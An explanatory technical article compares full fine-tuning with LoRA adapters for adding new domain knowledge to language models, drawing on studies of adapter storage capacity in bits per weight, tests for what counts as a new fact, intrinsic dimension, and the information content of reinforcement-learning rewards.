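# Full fine-tuning or LoRA for teaching a language model a new domain

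## What do full fine-tuning and LoRA change, and what counts as new knowledge?

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers learned in training. Developers first train the model on a huge, general collection of text (pretraining). They or their customers can then fine-tune it by training it further on something narrower, such as a company's manuals or a body of medical writing. The two main forms of fine-tuning are full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the existing weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Engineers' usual advice on which to choose for a new domain depends on what each method can change and on what "new" means.

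### Weights and training

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a typical model with seven billion weights. Most of the weights are in rectangular tables called weight matrices, and multiplying a list by a weight matrix produces a new list. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers, each containing an attention block and an MLP block. Attention blocks carry information from one token to another, so the list for a pronoun can include information from an earlier noun. MLP blocks process each token separately. They hold most of the weights and are responsible for much of the model's recall of facts.

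Training runs a passage through the model and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change to each trainable weight, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both use this procedure and differ only in which weights they update.

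### The LoRA correction

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method at Microsoft. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may add to it any matrix of the same shape. LoRA freezes W and allows only a correction of a particular form:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix. The user chooses the rank r, which is usually far smaller than d or k. A reduces the input from thousands of numbers to r numbers, and B expands those to d numbers. The correction can therefore respond to at most r independent directions in its input and change the output along at most r directions. The pairs of A and B for all the chosen matrices make up the adapter.

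Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model (the model before fine-tuning). If A also started at zero, neither matrix would have a gradient and neither would ever change. B changes first, and changes in A begin to matter only as B grows. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this to explain why LoRA's effective step size rises during training.

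The constant α scales the correction. Dividing by r keeps the correction's size roughly steady when the rank changes, because BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices and BA/r is their average. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* likewise describes the size of the update as depending mainly on α. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves at different ranks so close together that the team worried a bug was causing the rank setting to be ignored.

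The best α at high rank is less settled. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained rank-256 adapters on programming problems and found that α = 512 did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried. They recommend setting α to twice the rank. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for every rank and could not improve on it. This disagreement matters when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, because poor results from a badly scaled high-rank adapter can be mistaken for a limit of LoRA itself.

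After training, the user can add the correction to W, which leaves a model of the original size and speed, or store the correction separately as an adapter and load it when needed. Much of LoRA's popularity comes from this convenience and from the large savings in training memory.

### Counting the trainable weights

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. A LoRA adapter of rank r adds r × (4,096 + 4,096) trainable weights for the same matrix. At rank 16 that is 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the full count. At rank 256 it is 2,097,152, or 12.5%.

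At rank 2,048, LoRA trains as many weights as full fine-tuning. It still can't make every change that full fine-tuning can, because the product BA reaches only 2,048 of the 4,096 possible directions. An adapter that could express any change would need rank 4,096 and twice as many trainable numbers as the matrix it corrects. Ranks in practice are much lower. AWS's *LoRA*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud service, lists ranks from 8 to 128 and suggests starting at 16, while research comparisons often go up to 256 or 512.

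The adapter's total size also depends on which matrices get a correction. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices in their experiments and froze the MLP layers. Practitioners have since moved to adapting every matrix. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, Thinking Machines count about 3 million trainable weights in a rank-1 adapter on all matrices and about 700 million at rank 256. Two studies of LoRA on the same model can therefore use adapters that differ in size more than two hundredfold.

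### Two kinds of training data

Which weights may change is one decision. What the model trains on is another, and people often run the two together.

Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-token prediction, using unlabelled documents from the new domain. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes its purpose as internalizing specialized medical information. It usually requires a lot of text. Biderman and colleagues used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code in one experiment and up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text in another. The mathematical collection had only 14.7 billion tokens, so they repeated part of it. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues used 7.3 million German medical documents, about 9.5 billion tokens.

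Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains on pairs of prompts and desired responses, and commonly computes the loss only on the response. It needs much less text than continued pretraining. In Biderman and colleagues' comparison, the instruction sets held 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics, roughly 200 to 270 times fewer than were used for continued pretraining. Commercial users often work with even less, and Google Cloud gives hundreds to thousands of labelled examples as the typical size.

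These are conventions, though, and you can't tell from a dataset's size or format whether its content is new to the model. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026), Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues at Hitachi ran continued pretraining on 193 documents about one family of the company's software. The documents held only 18.3 million tokens and were mixed with general Japanese text. The team then trained the model on 12,305 question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the manuals. The software documents held fewer tokens than either of Biderman and colleagues' instruction sets, and the question-and-answer pairs were full of product facts, even though they were in instruction-tuning format.

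### When a fact is new

A base model has been trained on much of the public web, so it can already recall a lot of what a corpus of medical text contains. We need a test to identify what is new, and that test needs a clear definition of "knowledge". The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over this hypothesis to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

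Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced a test for new knowledge that other researchers have since used. They asked the base model each question with ten different prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen similar questions and their answers. For every prompt they recorded one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each question into one of four categories. The shares below are for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

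| Category | Result of the test | Example question and correct answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right under all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, a random draw sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
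| Unknown | No attempt right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

By this definition, new knowledge means the facts in the bottom row. Whether a fact is new depends on the model. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) applied a three-category version to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and classified 14,373 of 21,036 questions, about 68%, as Unknown. The earlier study, which used a different model and different questions, classified 36% as Unknown.

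The test measures what a model produces, which can differ from what its weights contain. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model failed to produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts yet scored it above every wrong candidate. Some Unknown facts are therefore probably already stored in the weights, and training a model to produce a stored fact may take less capacity than training it to store a new one. The test can also misclassify an unknown fact as known, since 170 attempts at a question with few plausible answers can hit the right one by luck. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing facts about people and places that do not exist. Gekhman and colleagues decided against this because invented facts might behave differently from real ones.

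### Knowledge, skill and the usual mixture

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer questions about its own drug protocols, which specify the antibiotic its wards give first for a certain infection, the dose, and when to switch. These protocols are new knowledge for the model. They have never left the hospital, so no prompt will get a base model to recall them. The model also can't work out one entry from the others, because the choices reflect local decisions, so it has to store each one.

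Suppose the model already answers drug questions well, and a clinic only wants every answer in a fixed format, with the drug, dose and interval on separate lines. The training examples contain plenty of medical facts, but the model only has to learn the format, which is the same for every answer. This adapts a skill the model already has. Google Cloud recommends small supervised datasets for strict output formatting, among other uses.

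*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that there is a real difference between learning a format and learning new facts. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. The model already has the facts for the HighlyKnown questions, so its accuracy on them shows whether it has learned the question-and-answer format. When only the attention layers could change, the model reached 95% on the known facts and 1% on the unknown ones. When only the MLP layers could change, it learned the format and 94% of the unknown facts, about the same as when all weights could change. So a model can learn the format with almost no new facts, but the experiment does not show that it can learn new facts without the format. The questions were short and artificial, but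 the result suggests that adapters confined to the attention layers, as the first LoRA adapters were, may add few new facts.

Real domains rarely come so neatly separated. Doll and colleagues saved 18 checkpoints while training each of eight Qwen models on German medical text. They tracked accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions and another model's preferences between free-text answers. The preference scores made 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy. The factor of two is rough, because only six models allowed a direct comparison and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). More detailed scores fit this pattern, with clarity and engagement levelling off early while factuality kept rising to the end. A model can learn the style of medical writing well before the facts, so a comparison of training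 methods that scores style may miss what is harder to learn.

In the Hitachi study, Tsunokake and colleagues split answering support questions into recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from them to a conclusion, and composing the reply. After training, the model did as well without the manual as the base model did with the relevant passages in its prompt, so recall was no longer the obstacle. Yet only 39% of its answers passed. Giving it the correct conclusions raised that figure considerably, so much of the remaining difficulty was in the reasoning. The percentages are shaky because there were only ten test questions, but the distinction is useful because a model can fail in a new domain for reasons unrelated to how many facts its weights can take in.

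### The recommendation

The common advice is to use LoRA to adapt skills the model already has, and full fine-tuning to teach it the knowledge of a new domain. AWS's *FFT*, the full fine-tuning page of the same Amazon documentation, recommends full fine-tuning for "large domain shifts where the model needs fundamental knowledge changes", while the LoRA page describes LoRA as suitable for "most use cases". *lora vs full finetuning*, a guide by machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka, calls LoRA a good fit when the pretrained model has most of the required capability. Raschka suggests that full fine-tuning may help with a large domain shift, but he would still try a well-tuned LoRA run first.

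Researchers use slightly different criteria for when LoRA is suitable. Biderman and colleagues recommend it for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on models for statistics, warns that methods like LoRA may be less effective when a model's domain knowledge needs substantial restructuring, and proposes continued pretraining instead. But LoRA can also be used for continued pretraining, so these are two separate choices. The Hitachi case shows why the criterion matters. Training on its 18.3 million tokens of unfamiliar manuals counts as continued pretraining and as teaching new knowledge, but that is little text for an adapter with hundreds of millions of trainable weights.

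Two arguments support the advice. The capacity argument is that an adapter can store only a few bits per trainable weight, so one with too few weights cannot memorize everything in a large domain. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight in a small model. The rank argument is that learning a new domain changes the weight matrices in many more independent directions than a product of two thin matrices can.

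## How much information can a LoRA adapter hold?

The capacity argument depends on how many bits an adapter can store and how many bits a new domain contains. Researchers have measured the first fairly well on small models. The argument's main weakness is that the second is much harder to estimate.

### Measuring storage in bits

Pletenev and colleagues counted the facts an adapter learned, but that count depends on how much information each fact contains. Measuring in bits accounts for this difference, since the answer to a yes-or-no question takes one bit to record and a ten-digit phone number takes 33.

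A language model can compress text through arithmetic coding, a standard technique that uses the model's probabilities to encode each token. More probable tokens take fewer bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The total number of bits for a text is its codelength. Training on the text raises the probabilities of its tokens and shortens the codelength, so the reduction shows how much information the model has stored.

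With ordinary text, though, the saving has two possible causes. A model may encode a medical article in fewer bits because it has memorized the article or because it has become better at medical English in general. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed the ambiguity by training on random tokens. Each of their sequences has 64 tokens, picked independently from a set of 2,048 with equal chances. Picking one of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. This is its entropy, and no code can do better on average without information about the particular sequence. Random tokens have no grammar, and one sequence gives no clue to another, so any saving below 704 bits must come from memory. For a sequence x to which the model gives probability p(x), the memorized bits are

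$$m(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; 704 - \ell(x)\bigr), \qquad \ell(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

where ℓ(x) is the codelength. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, the codelength is 64 bits and the model has memorized the other 640. The researchers add up m(x) over the whole training set and repeat the experiment with larger sets until the total stops rising. The highest total is the model's capacity.

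Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models with up to 20 million weights from scratch, for a million steps each, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier measured about 2 bits per weight with a different kind of data. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender, for a total of about 48 bits per person, excluding the name. They trained models from scratch on biographies of these people and counted only the bits in the facts, not the wording. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. Those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1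 bit per weight.

The number of bits stored per weight depends on the kind of data and the amount of training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers that memorized random labels. Applying such a figure to other data or a different amount of training is an extrapolation.

### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Kaizhen Tan, Heqing Du and Yang Feng applied the random-token method to adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. Their main model has only 2.2 million weights, which let them train for up to 256,000 steps with 512 sequences per step. They pretrained it on Wikipedia text, then trained either all its weights or only an adapter on random sequences.

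| What they trained | Trainable weights | Bits per weight after 16,000 steps | Bits per weight after 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

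These measurements are close to the real limits. Giving the rank-16 adapter four times as many sequences raised the total it stored by only about 5%. Doubling the training time from 128,000 to 256,000 steps added 2 to 7%, depending on the configuration. On random sequences outside the training set, the models saved less than a quarter of a bit each, so what they stored was specific to the training data.

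The rank-16 adapter stored 86% as much information per weight as full fine-tuning, and the rank-1 adapter stored about 60% as much. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplied the trainable weights by 16 and the stored information by about 23. A low-rank adapter therefore holds somewhat less than its size suggests, but the number of weights matters much more. Full fine-tuning stored about 13 times as much in total as the rank-16 adapter, mostly because it trained 11 times as many weights.

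How much an adapter stores also depends on which layers it is attached to. Of three adapters in the table that are almost the same size, the one on the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as the one on the attention layers. Tan, Du and Feng point out that an MLP adapter changes a token's own list of numbers directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier tokens. Attention weights may simply learn more slowly, since the MLP adapter's lead shrank with training, from 1.9 times at 16,000 steps. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar in models trained from scratch without MLP layers. With 1,000 exposures per fact, those models still stored about 2 bits per weight, but with 100 exposures they fell behind ordinary models by a factor of more than 1.5.

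Few people will train an adapter for as long as Tan, Du and Feng did, so the gap early in training is more useful in practice. That gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights. After 16,000 steps, an MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per weight, while an attention adapter of about the same size stored 0.53. At a higher learning rate, the attention adapter stored nothing measurable.

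Rank-1 adapters on all the matrices of Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and the figures were still rising when training ended. Adapters on Pythia, an older family of models, stored only 0.7 to 1.3. Part of the reason is that pretrained models start out worse than uniform guessing at predicting random data. Before the adapter is trained, Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits on average to encode a random sequence of 704 bits, because it was trained on language. The adapter has to remove the extra 364 bits before any memorization registers in the measurement. For the smallest Pythia model, the excess is 1,254 bits.

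Pretraining does not seem to increase how much an adapter can store. Tan, Du and Feng attached a rank-16 adapter to a frozen model with random weights. At first the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the scale of the frozen output layer was too small for any token to get a probability above about 2%. When they added one trainable number to rescale the outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight, slightly more than the 2.96 stored on the pretrained model with the same addition. With real text, pretraining does help, because what the base model already knows leaves fewer bits to store.

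### How many bits are in a domain?

Thinking Machines use a figure of 2 bits per weight to reason about what LoRA can learn, which is at the low end of Tan, Du and Feng's main results. None of these studies measured adapter capacity this way on a model above 1.5 billion weights, so the figure is only a rough guide for Llama-3.1-8B.

Thinking Machines estimate the information in a corpus by adding up the model's loss over the first pass through the data, when the model predicts each passage before training on it. The total, in bits, is the length of the message if the corpus is sent to someone who has the same base model and repeats the same training as the passages arrive. It is therefore an upper bound on what the model would have to store to reproduce the corpus word for word. Thinking Machines put the usual figure at around 1 bit per token, so 50 million tokens come to about 50 million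 bits and 5 billion tokens to about 5 billion bits.

| What is trained in Llama-3.1-8B | Weights | Capacity at 2 bits per weight | Share of 50 million tokens | Share of 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 3 million | 6 million bits | 12% | 0.1% |
| Rank-16 adapter | 44 million | 88 million bits | all | 2% |
| Rank-256 adapter | 0.70 billion | 1.4 billion bits | all | 28% |
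| All weights | 8 billion | 16 billion bits | all | all |

On these numbers, a rank-16 adapter could memorize the smaller corpus with capacity left over. The larger corpus would need a rank of about 900, which means about 2.5 billion adapter weights, nearly a third as many as the model has. Even at a higher capacity of 3.4 bits per weight, a rank-256 adapter would hold less than half of the larger corpus's 5 billion bits.

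By this estimate, an adapter could hold some of the corpora in the studies already described but not others. Hitachi's 18.3 million tokens of software manuals would fit in a rank-4 adapter at 1 bit per token. The manuals were unfamiliar to the model and may well have needed more than that, but even at 4 bits per token they would fit at rank 16. At 1 bit per token, Doll and colleagues' 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text would need almost seven times the capacity of a rank-256 adapter. Biderman and colleagues' 20 billion tokens of code would exceed even the 16 billion bits that an entire eight-billion-weight model could hold if it stored nothing else, so full fine-tuning couldn't memorize all of it either.

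One bit per token is an average over text that the model can mostly predict. Lists of part numbers or laboratory codes contain far more information per token. Llama's tokenizer splits a ten-digit phone number into about four tokens, so an unpredictable number contains around 8 bits per token. Anyone with a corpus and a base model can check the figure for their own text by running the model over a sample and adding up the loss.

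### What the estimate gets wrong

The calculation treats learning a domain as memorizing its documents, which few people need. A doctor who asks about a drug protocol wants the drug and the dose, not the original wording. Thinking Machines say that the description length overstates what a model must learn to predict new text from the same source, and they leave the true requirement as an open question.

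One of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets shows how large the overstatement can be. They had a language model write 40 different biographies for each of a million invented people, which produced 22 gigabytes of text, or roughly 5 billion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 5 billion bits for this corpus, but the facts in it, including the names, come to about 55 million bits. The corpus looks too big for a rank-256 adapter, yet its facts would fit in a rank-16 one. The example is extreme because every fact appears 40 times. Measuring the loss would also give a lower total than the rule of thumb, since facts become easier to predict once the model has learned them. But textbooks, guidelines and review articles in real domains also repeat the same facts in different words.

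The training loss counts every token, however, so an adapter also uses capacity on incidental detail. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about a huge population of other invented people, most of whom appeared at most once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the extra text. With 1,000 exposures, it still stored 1.3 times less. When the extra text instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. So a long tail of one-off details takes up more capacity than repeated boilerplate. The number of bits an adapter needs for a real domain should lie between the information content of the useful facts and the length of the full text, but nobody has a good way to estimate where.

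The table's figure of 16 billion bits for full fine-tuning also treats the model's weights as blank. Meta trained the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, far more than it could memorize, and Morris and colleagues find that models fill their capacity before they begin to generalize. New information therefore has to compete with old. In Tan, Du and Feng's experiment, full fine-tuning of a pretrained model stored 3.95 bits per weight, about as much as Morris and colleagues found in models trained from scratch at the same precision (3.83). Tan, Du and Feng measured only how much of the random sequences the model stored, not how much earlier knowledge it kept, but a pretrained model that stores about as much new material as an empty one has probably lost much of what it held before.

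An adapter, by contrast, starts with a correction of zero, so all its capacity is available for the new data. Training it can still damage some old knowledge, because the correction changes the output of the same matrices. Still, the fair comparison is between the adapter's capacity and the part of the model's capacity that its owner is willing to overwrite, which could be much less than 16 billion bits.

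Both corrections weaken the case for full fine-tuning, but it still applies to corpora of many billions of varied tokens, because even a small fraction of their description length exceeds an ordinary adapter's capacity.

### Why adapters fill up early

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapters ran out of space on small datasets, which would almost never happen if 2 bits per weight were a practical guide. The team trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using datasets of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. The data was either a phone book of invented names and ten-digit numbers, written as questions and answers, or a set of counterfactual edits, such as "Paris is in Italy", which contradict what the base model has learned. For the phone book, an answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly.

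At each rank, performance held steady up to a certain load and then dropped sharply, with the drop coming at smaller loads for lower ranks. Back and colleagues conclude that an adapter has a finite capacity set by its rank, and they advise matching the rank to the amount of knowledge it needs to hold.

The phone books were tiny compared with an adapter's theoretical capacity, though. An entry takes around 27 tokens, so the largest phone book tested, at 20,000 tokens, has about 740 entries. At 33 bits per number, that is roughly 25,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on all of Llama's matrices has more than 5 million weights and, at 2 bits each, room for over 10 million bits, so the phone book would fill about 0.25% of it. In a separate test with 64,000 tokens, a single rank-32 adapter was also overloaded, at an even smaller share of its theoretical capacity.

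The short training probably explains much of this. Back and colleagues trained every adapter on these two datasets for 1,500 steps with a batch size of 8, whatever the load. If each item in a batch is one entry, each adapter was trained on 12,000 entries, counting repeats. Each entry would then appear more than 300 times with 1,000 tokens of phone book, but only about 16 times with 20,000 tokens. The drop in performance at higher loads may therefore be due as much to fewer repetitions as to a full adapter. Repetition matters a great deal for arbitrary facts. When Tan, Du and Feng hid random eight-digit identifiers in ordinary supervised training data, a rank-4 adapter stored 4.5 of an identifier's 26.4 bits after 3 exposures, 18.9 after 12 and 23.8 after 48. In their capacity measurements, the rank-16 adapter in the table was trained on each sequence about 32,000 times.

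If the adapters mainly lacked training time, their scaling may explain why a higher rank still helped. Back and colleagues set α equal to the rank, which cancels the usual division by r, so at the same learning rate a higher-rank adapter changes the model faster. Some of the benefit they attribute to capacity could therefore come from faster training. Training each rank to convergence at its own best learning rate would separate the two effects.

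Scoring by exact match also makes an adapter look fuller than it is. Suppose a model is certain of nine digits of a phone number and gives the correct tenth digit a probability of 0.3, but gives a wrong digit 0.4. It has stored about 31.5 of the 33 bits, yet its answer scores zero. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that such weakly learned tokens account for many failures of exact recall. If the model picks the most probable token at each step, it always gets a token right when that token's probability is above one half. Below one half, another token may be more probable, and one wrong token can lead to errors in everything after it. In the paper's tests with long random sequences, the correct token's probability stayed below one half at some positions even as the rank increased. The average loss was often still close to zero because the easy tokens far outnumbered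 the hard ones.

Ordinary training keeps pushing up the probability of tokens the model already gets right, so Xu and colleagues computed the loss only on tokens whose probability was still below one half. They tested this on phone books of about 250 to 8,000 entries, with a rank-64 adapter on the MLP block of a single Llama layer. The model reproduced 59% of the numbers on average after ordinary training and 87% with the new objective. A version that also concentrated on the area around the first mistake and introduced entries gradually reached 100%. The adapter had about 3.5 million weights, enough for 7 million bits, and the largest phone book contained less than 300,000 bits. The loss had already levelled off under ordinary training, so more steps would probably not have helped. On Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary training reached 100% at the same rank.

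An adapter that fails to recall new facts may therefore still have room for them. If its capacity in bits is well above what the facts require, more repetitions or a better learning rate are worth trying before a higher rank.

The same caution applies to Back and colleagues' finding that small adapters are the most efficient. They divided the largest load an adapter could handle by its number of weights and found the best ratio near rank 4. But the loads in their tests span a factor of 20 and the adapter sizes a factor of 512. A rank-1,024 adapter that recalled all 20,000 tokens perfectly would still have a low ratio, because the test had nothing more for it to store. This may explain why the finding seems to contradict Tan, Du and Feng, who measured more bits per weight at rank 16 than at rank 1. The result may be a good reason to spread many small, separate collections of facts over several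 low-rank adapters, but it is weak evidence about the best rank for a corpus of 50 million tokens.

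## Why does adapting an existing skill need so little capacity?

An adapter has to store arbitrary facts one by one, but when a model can nearly do a task already, its frozen weights contain most of what the task requires. Before LoRA existed, researchers had measured how little such tasks require beyond those weights, and their results inspired LoRA.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for the fewest numbers that would be enough to fine-tune a model. They trained a short list of d numbers and used a fixed random matrix P to spread them over all the weights:

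$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\,\theta_d$$

θ₀ is the base model's weights, and θ_d is the list of trained numbers, which all start at zero. Each trained number moves the whole model along one random direction. The researchers tried lists of many lengths. The task's intrinsic dimension is the shortest length that reached 90% of full fine-tuning's score.

RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with 355 million weights, needed only 207 trainable numbers to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, and 774 to judge whether two questions had the same meaning. The question dataset has 363,000 training pairs, about a hundred times as many as the paraphrase dataset's roughly 3,700, but the question task needed less than four times as many trainable numbers.

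Pretraining seems to be why adaptation needs so few numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks at regular checkpoints. It kept falling as pretraining went on, although the pretraining data did not include the tasks. Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers. The researchers interpret the intrinsic dimension as the length of a task's description for someone who already has the model, and that description is less than a kilobyte for the paraphrase task.

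The 90% threshold is lenient, though. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large gets about 91% on the paraphrase task, so a list needs only about 82% to pass, and each question has only two possible answers. Gaining the remaining nine points could take far more numbers.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in current models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They measured the length of programs that get a given score from a model, counting any data or adapter weights the programs need. Programs of 151 kilobytes, or 1.2 million bits, were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. That much information would fit in a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B. But getting the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, more than a rank-256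 adapter can hold. These lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist.

### The low-rank hypothesis

Hu and colleagues took the low intrinsic dimension as a hint that fine-tuning changes each weight matrix in only a few independent directions. This does not follow automatically, because a single trained number multiplying a fixed random matrix can change a weight matrix in all of its directions at once. The low-rank idea was therefore a new hypothesis that needed its own test.

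Their largest test used GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights.

| Task | What the model has to do | Full fine-tuning | LoRA with 4.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | Turn a question about a table into a database query | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| SAMSum | Summarize a chat (score for word overlap with a human summary) | 52.0 | 53.8 |

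Raising the rank made almost no difference for GPT-3. With LoRA applied to two of the attention matrices in each layer, rank 1 scored 73.4% on WikiSQL and rank 64 scored 73.5%. On MultiNLI, they scored 91.3% and 91.4%. But GPT-3's matrices are 12,288 numbers wide, so even the rank-1 adapter has 4.7 million weights, enough to store several million bits.

In all three tasks, the prompt contains the particular facts the model needs: the column names, the two sentences or the chat. The model has to read them and produce the right kind of output, using English and query syntax it had probably learned from the web. The same is true of most of the paper's other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or describing a restaurant from a list of its attributes. With the hospital's drug protocols, by contrast, the prompt names an infection and the answer has to come from the weights.

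A model can have an existing skill in this sense and still perform poorly when prompted to use it. When Hu and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 40.6% on MultiNLI, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning more than doubled that score, even with a rank-1 adapter.

Hu and colleagues concluded that LoRA amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasize, which may explain why adapting an existing skill needs so little capacity. They took a rank-4 correction to a matrix in one of GPT-3's middle layers and measured how strongly the original matrix already acted along the same directions. The strength was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own strongest ones. The correction had a strength of 6.91, about 21.5 times the original matrix's strength along those directions. This evidence comes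 from one matrix in one layer, and at rank 64 the factor is only about 2.

Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, did not expect a small rank to work for every task. In a footnote, they say that retraining the whole model could certainly beat a low-rank adapter on a task in a language missing from the pretraining data. The advice to use full fine-tuning for new domains essentially dates back to their paper. Biderman and colleagues later objected that the tasks behind the low-rank hypothesis are easy for modern models, so success on them is weak evidence about harder material.

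### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning gives an even stronger reason to expect small adapters to be enough. The model writes its own attempts instead of learning from example answers, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Policy-gradient methods do this by following a gradient weighted by the reward. GRPO, a widely used one, samples a group of attempts at each problem and calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average.

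Thinking Machines argue that such an attempt, or episode, teaches the model only about one bit. The update from an episode is

$$G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$$

where Adv is the advantage and S is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make this attempt more probable. The model can compute S without knowing whether the attempt was right. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so the update cannot carry more information about what earns reward than the advantage does:

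$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

Here R is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, I is the information the update gives about R, and H is the entropy of the advantage. However long the attempt, a right-or-wrong reward carries one bit if the model succeeds half the time, about 0.47 bits if it succeeds 90% of the time, and nothing if it always fails. But in supervised training, every token of the example answer carries information, so a thousand-token answer can supply around a thousand times as much.

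In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. Each attempt supplied at most one bit, for a total of about 320,000 bits at most. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has nearly ten times as many weights, 3 million, and each can store about two bits. Thinking Machines makes the same calculation for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained on 5.3 million episodes and so received at most about 5.3 million bits. At one bit per token, supervised training supplies that much in 5.3 million tokens, less than a third of the tokens in the Hitachi manuals.

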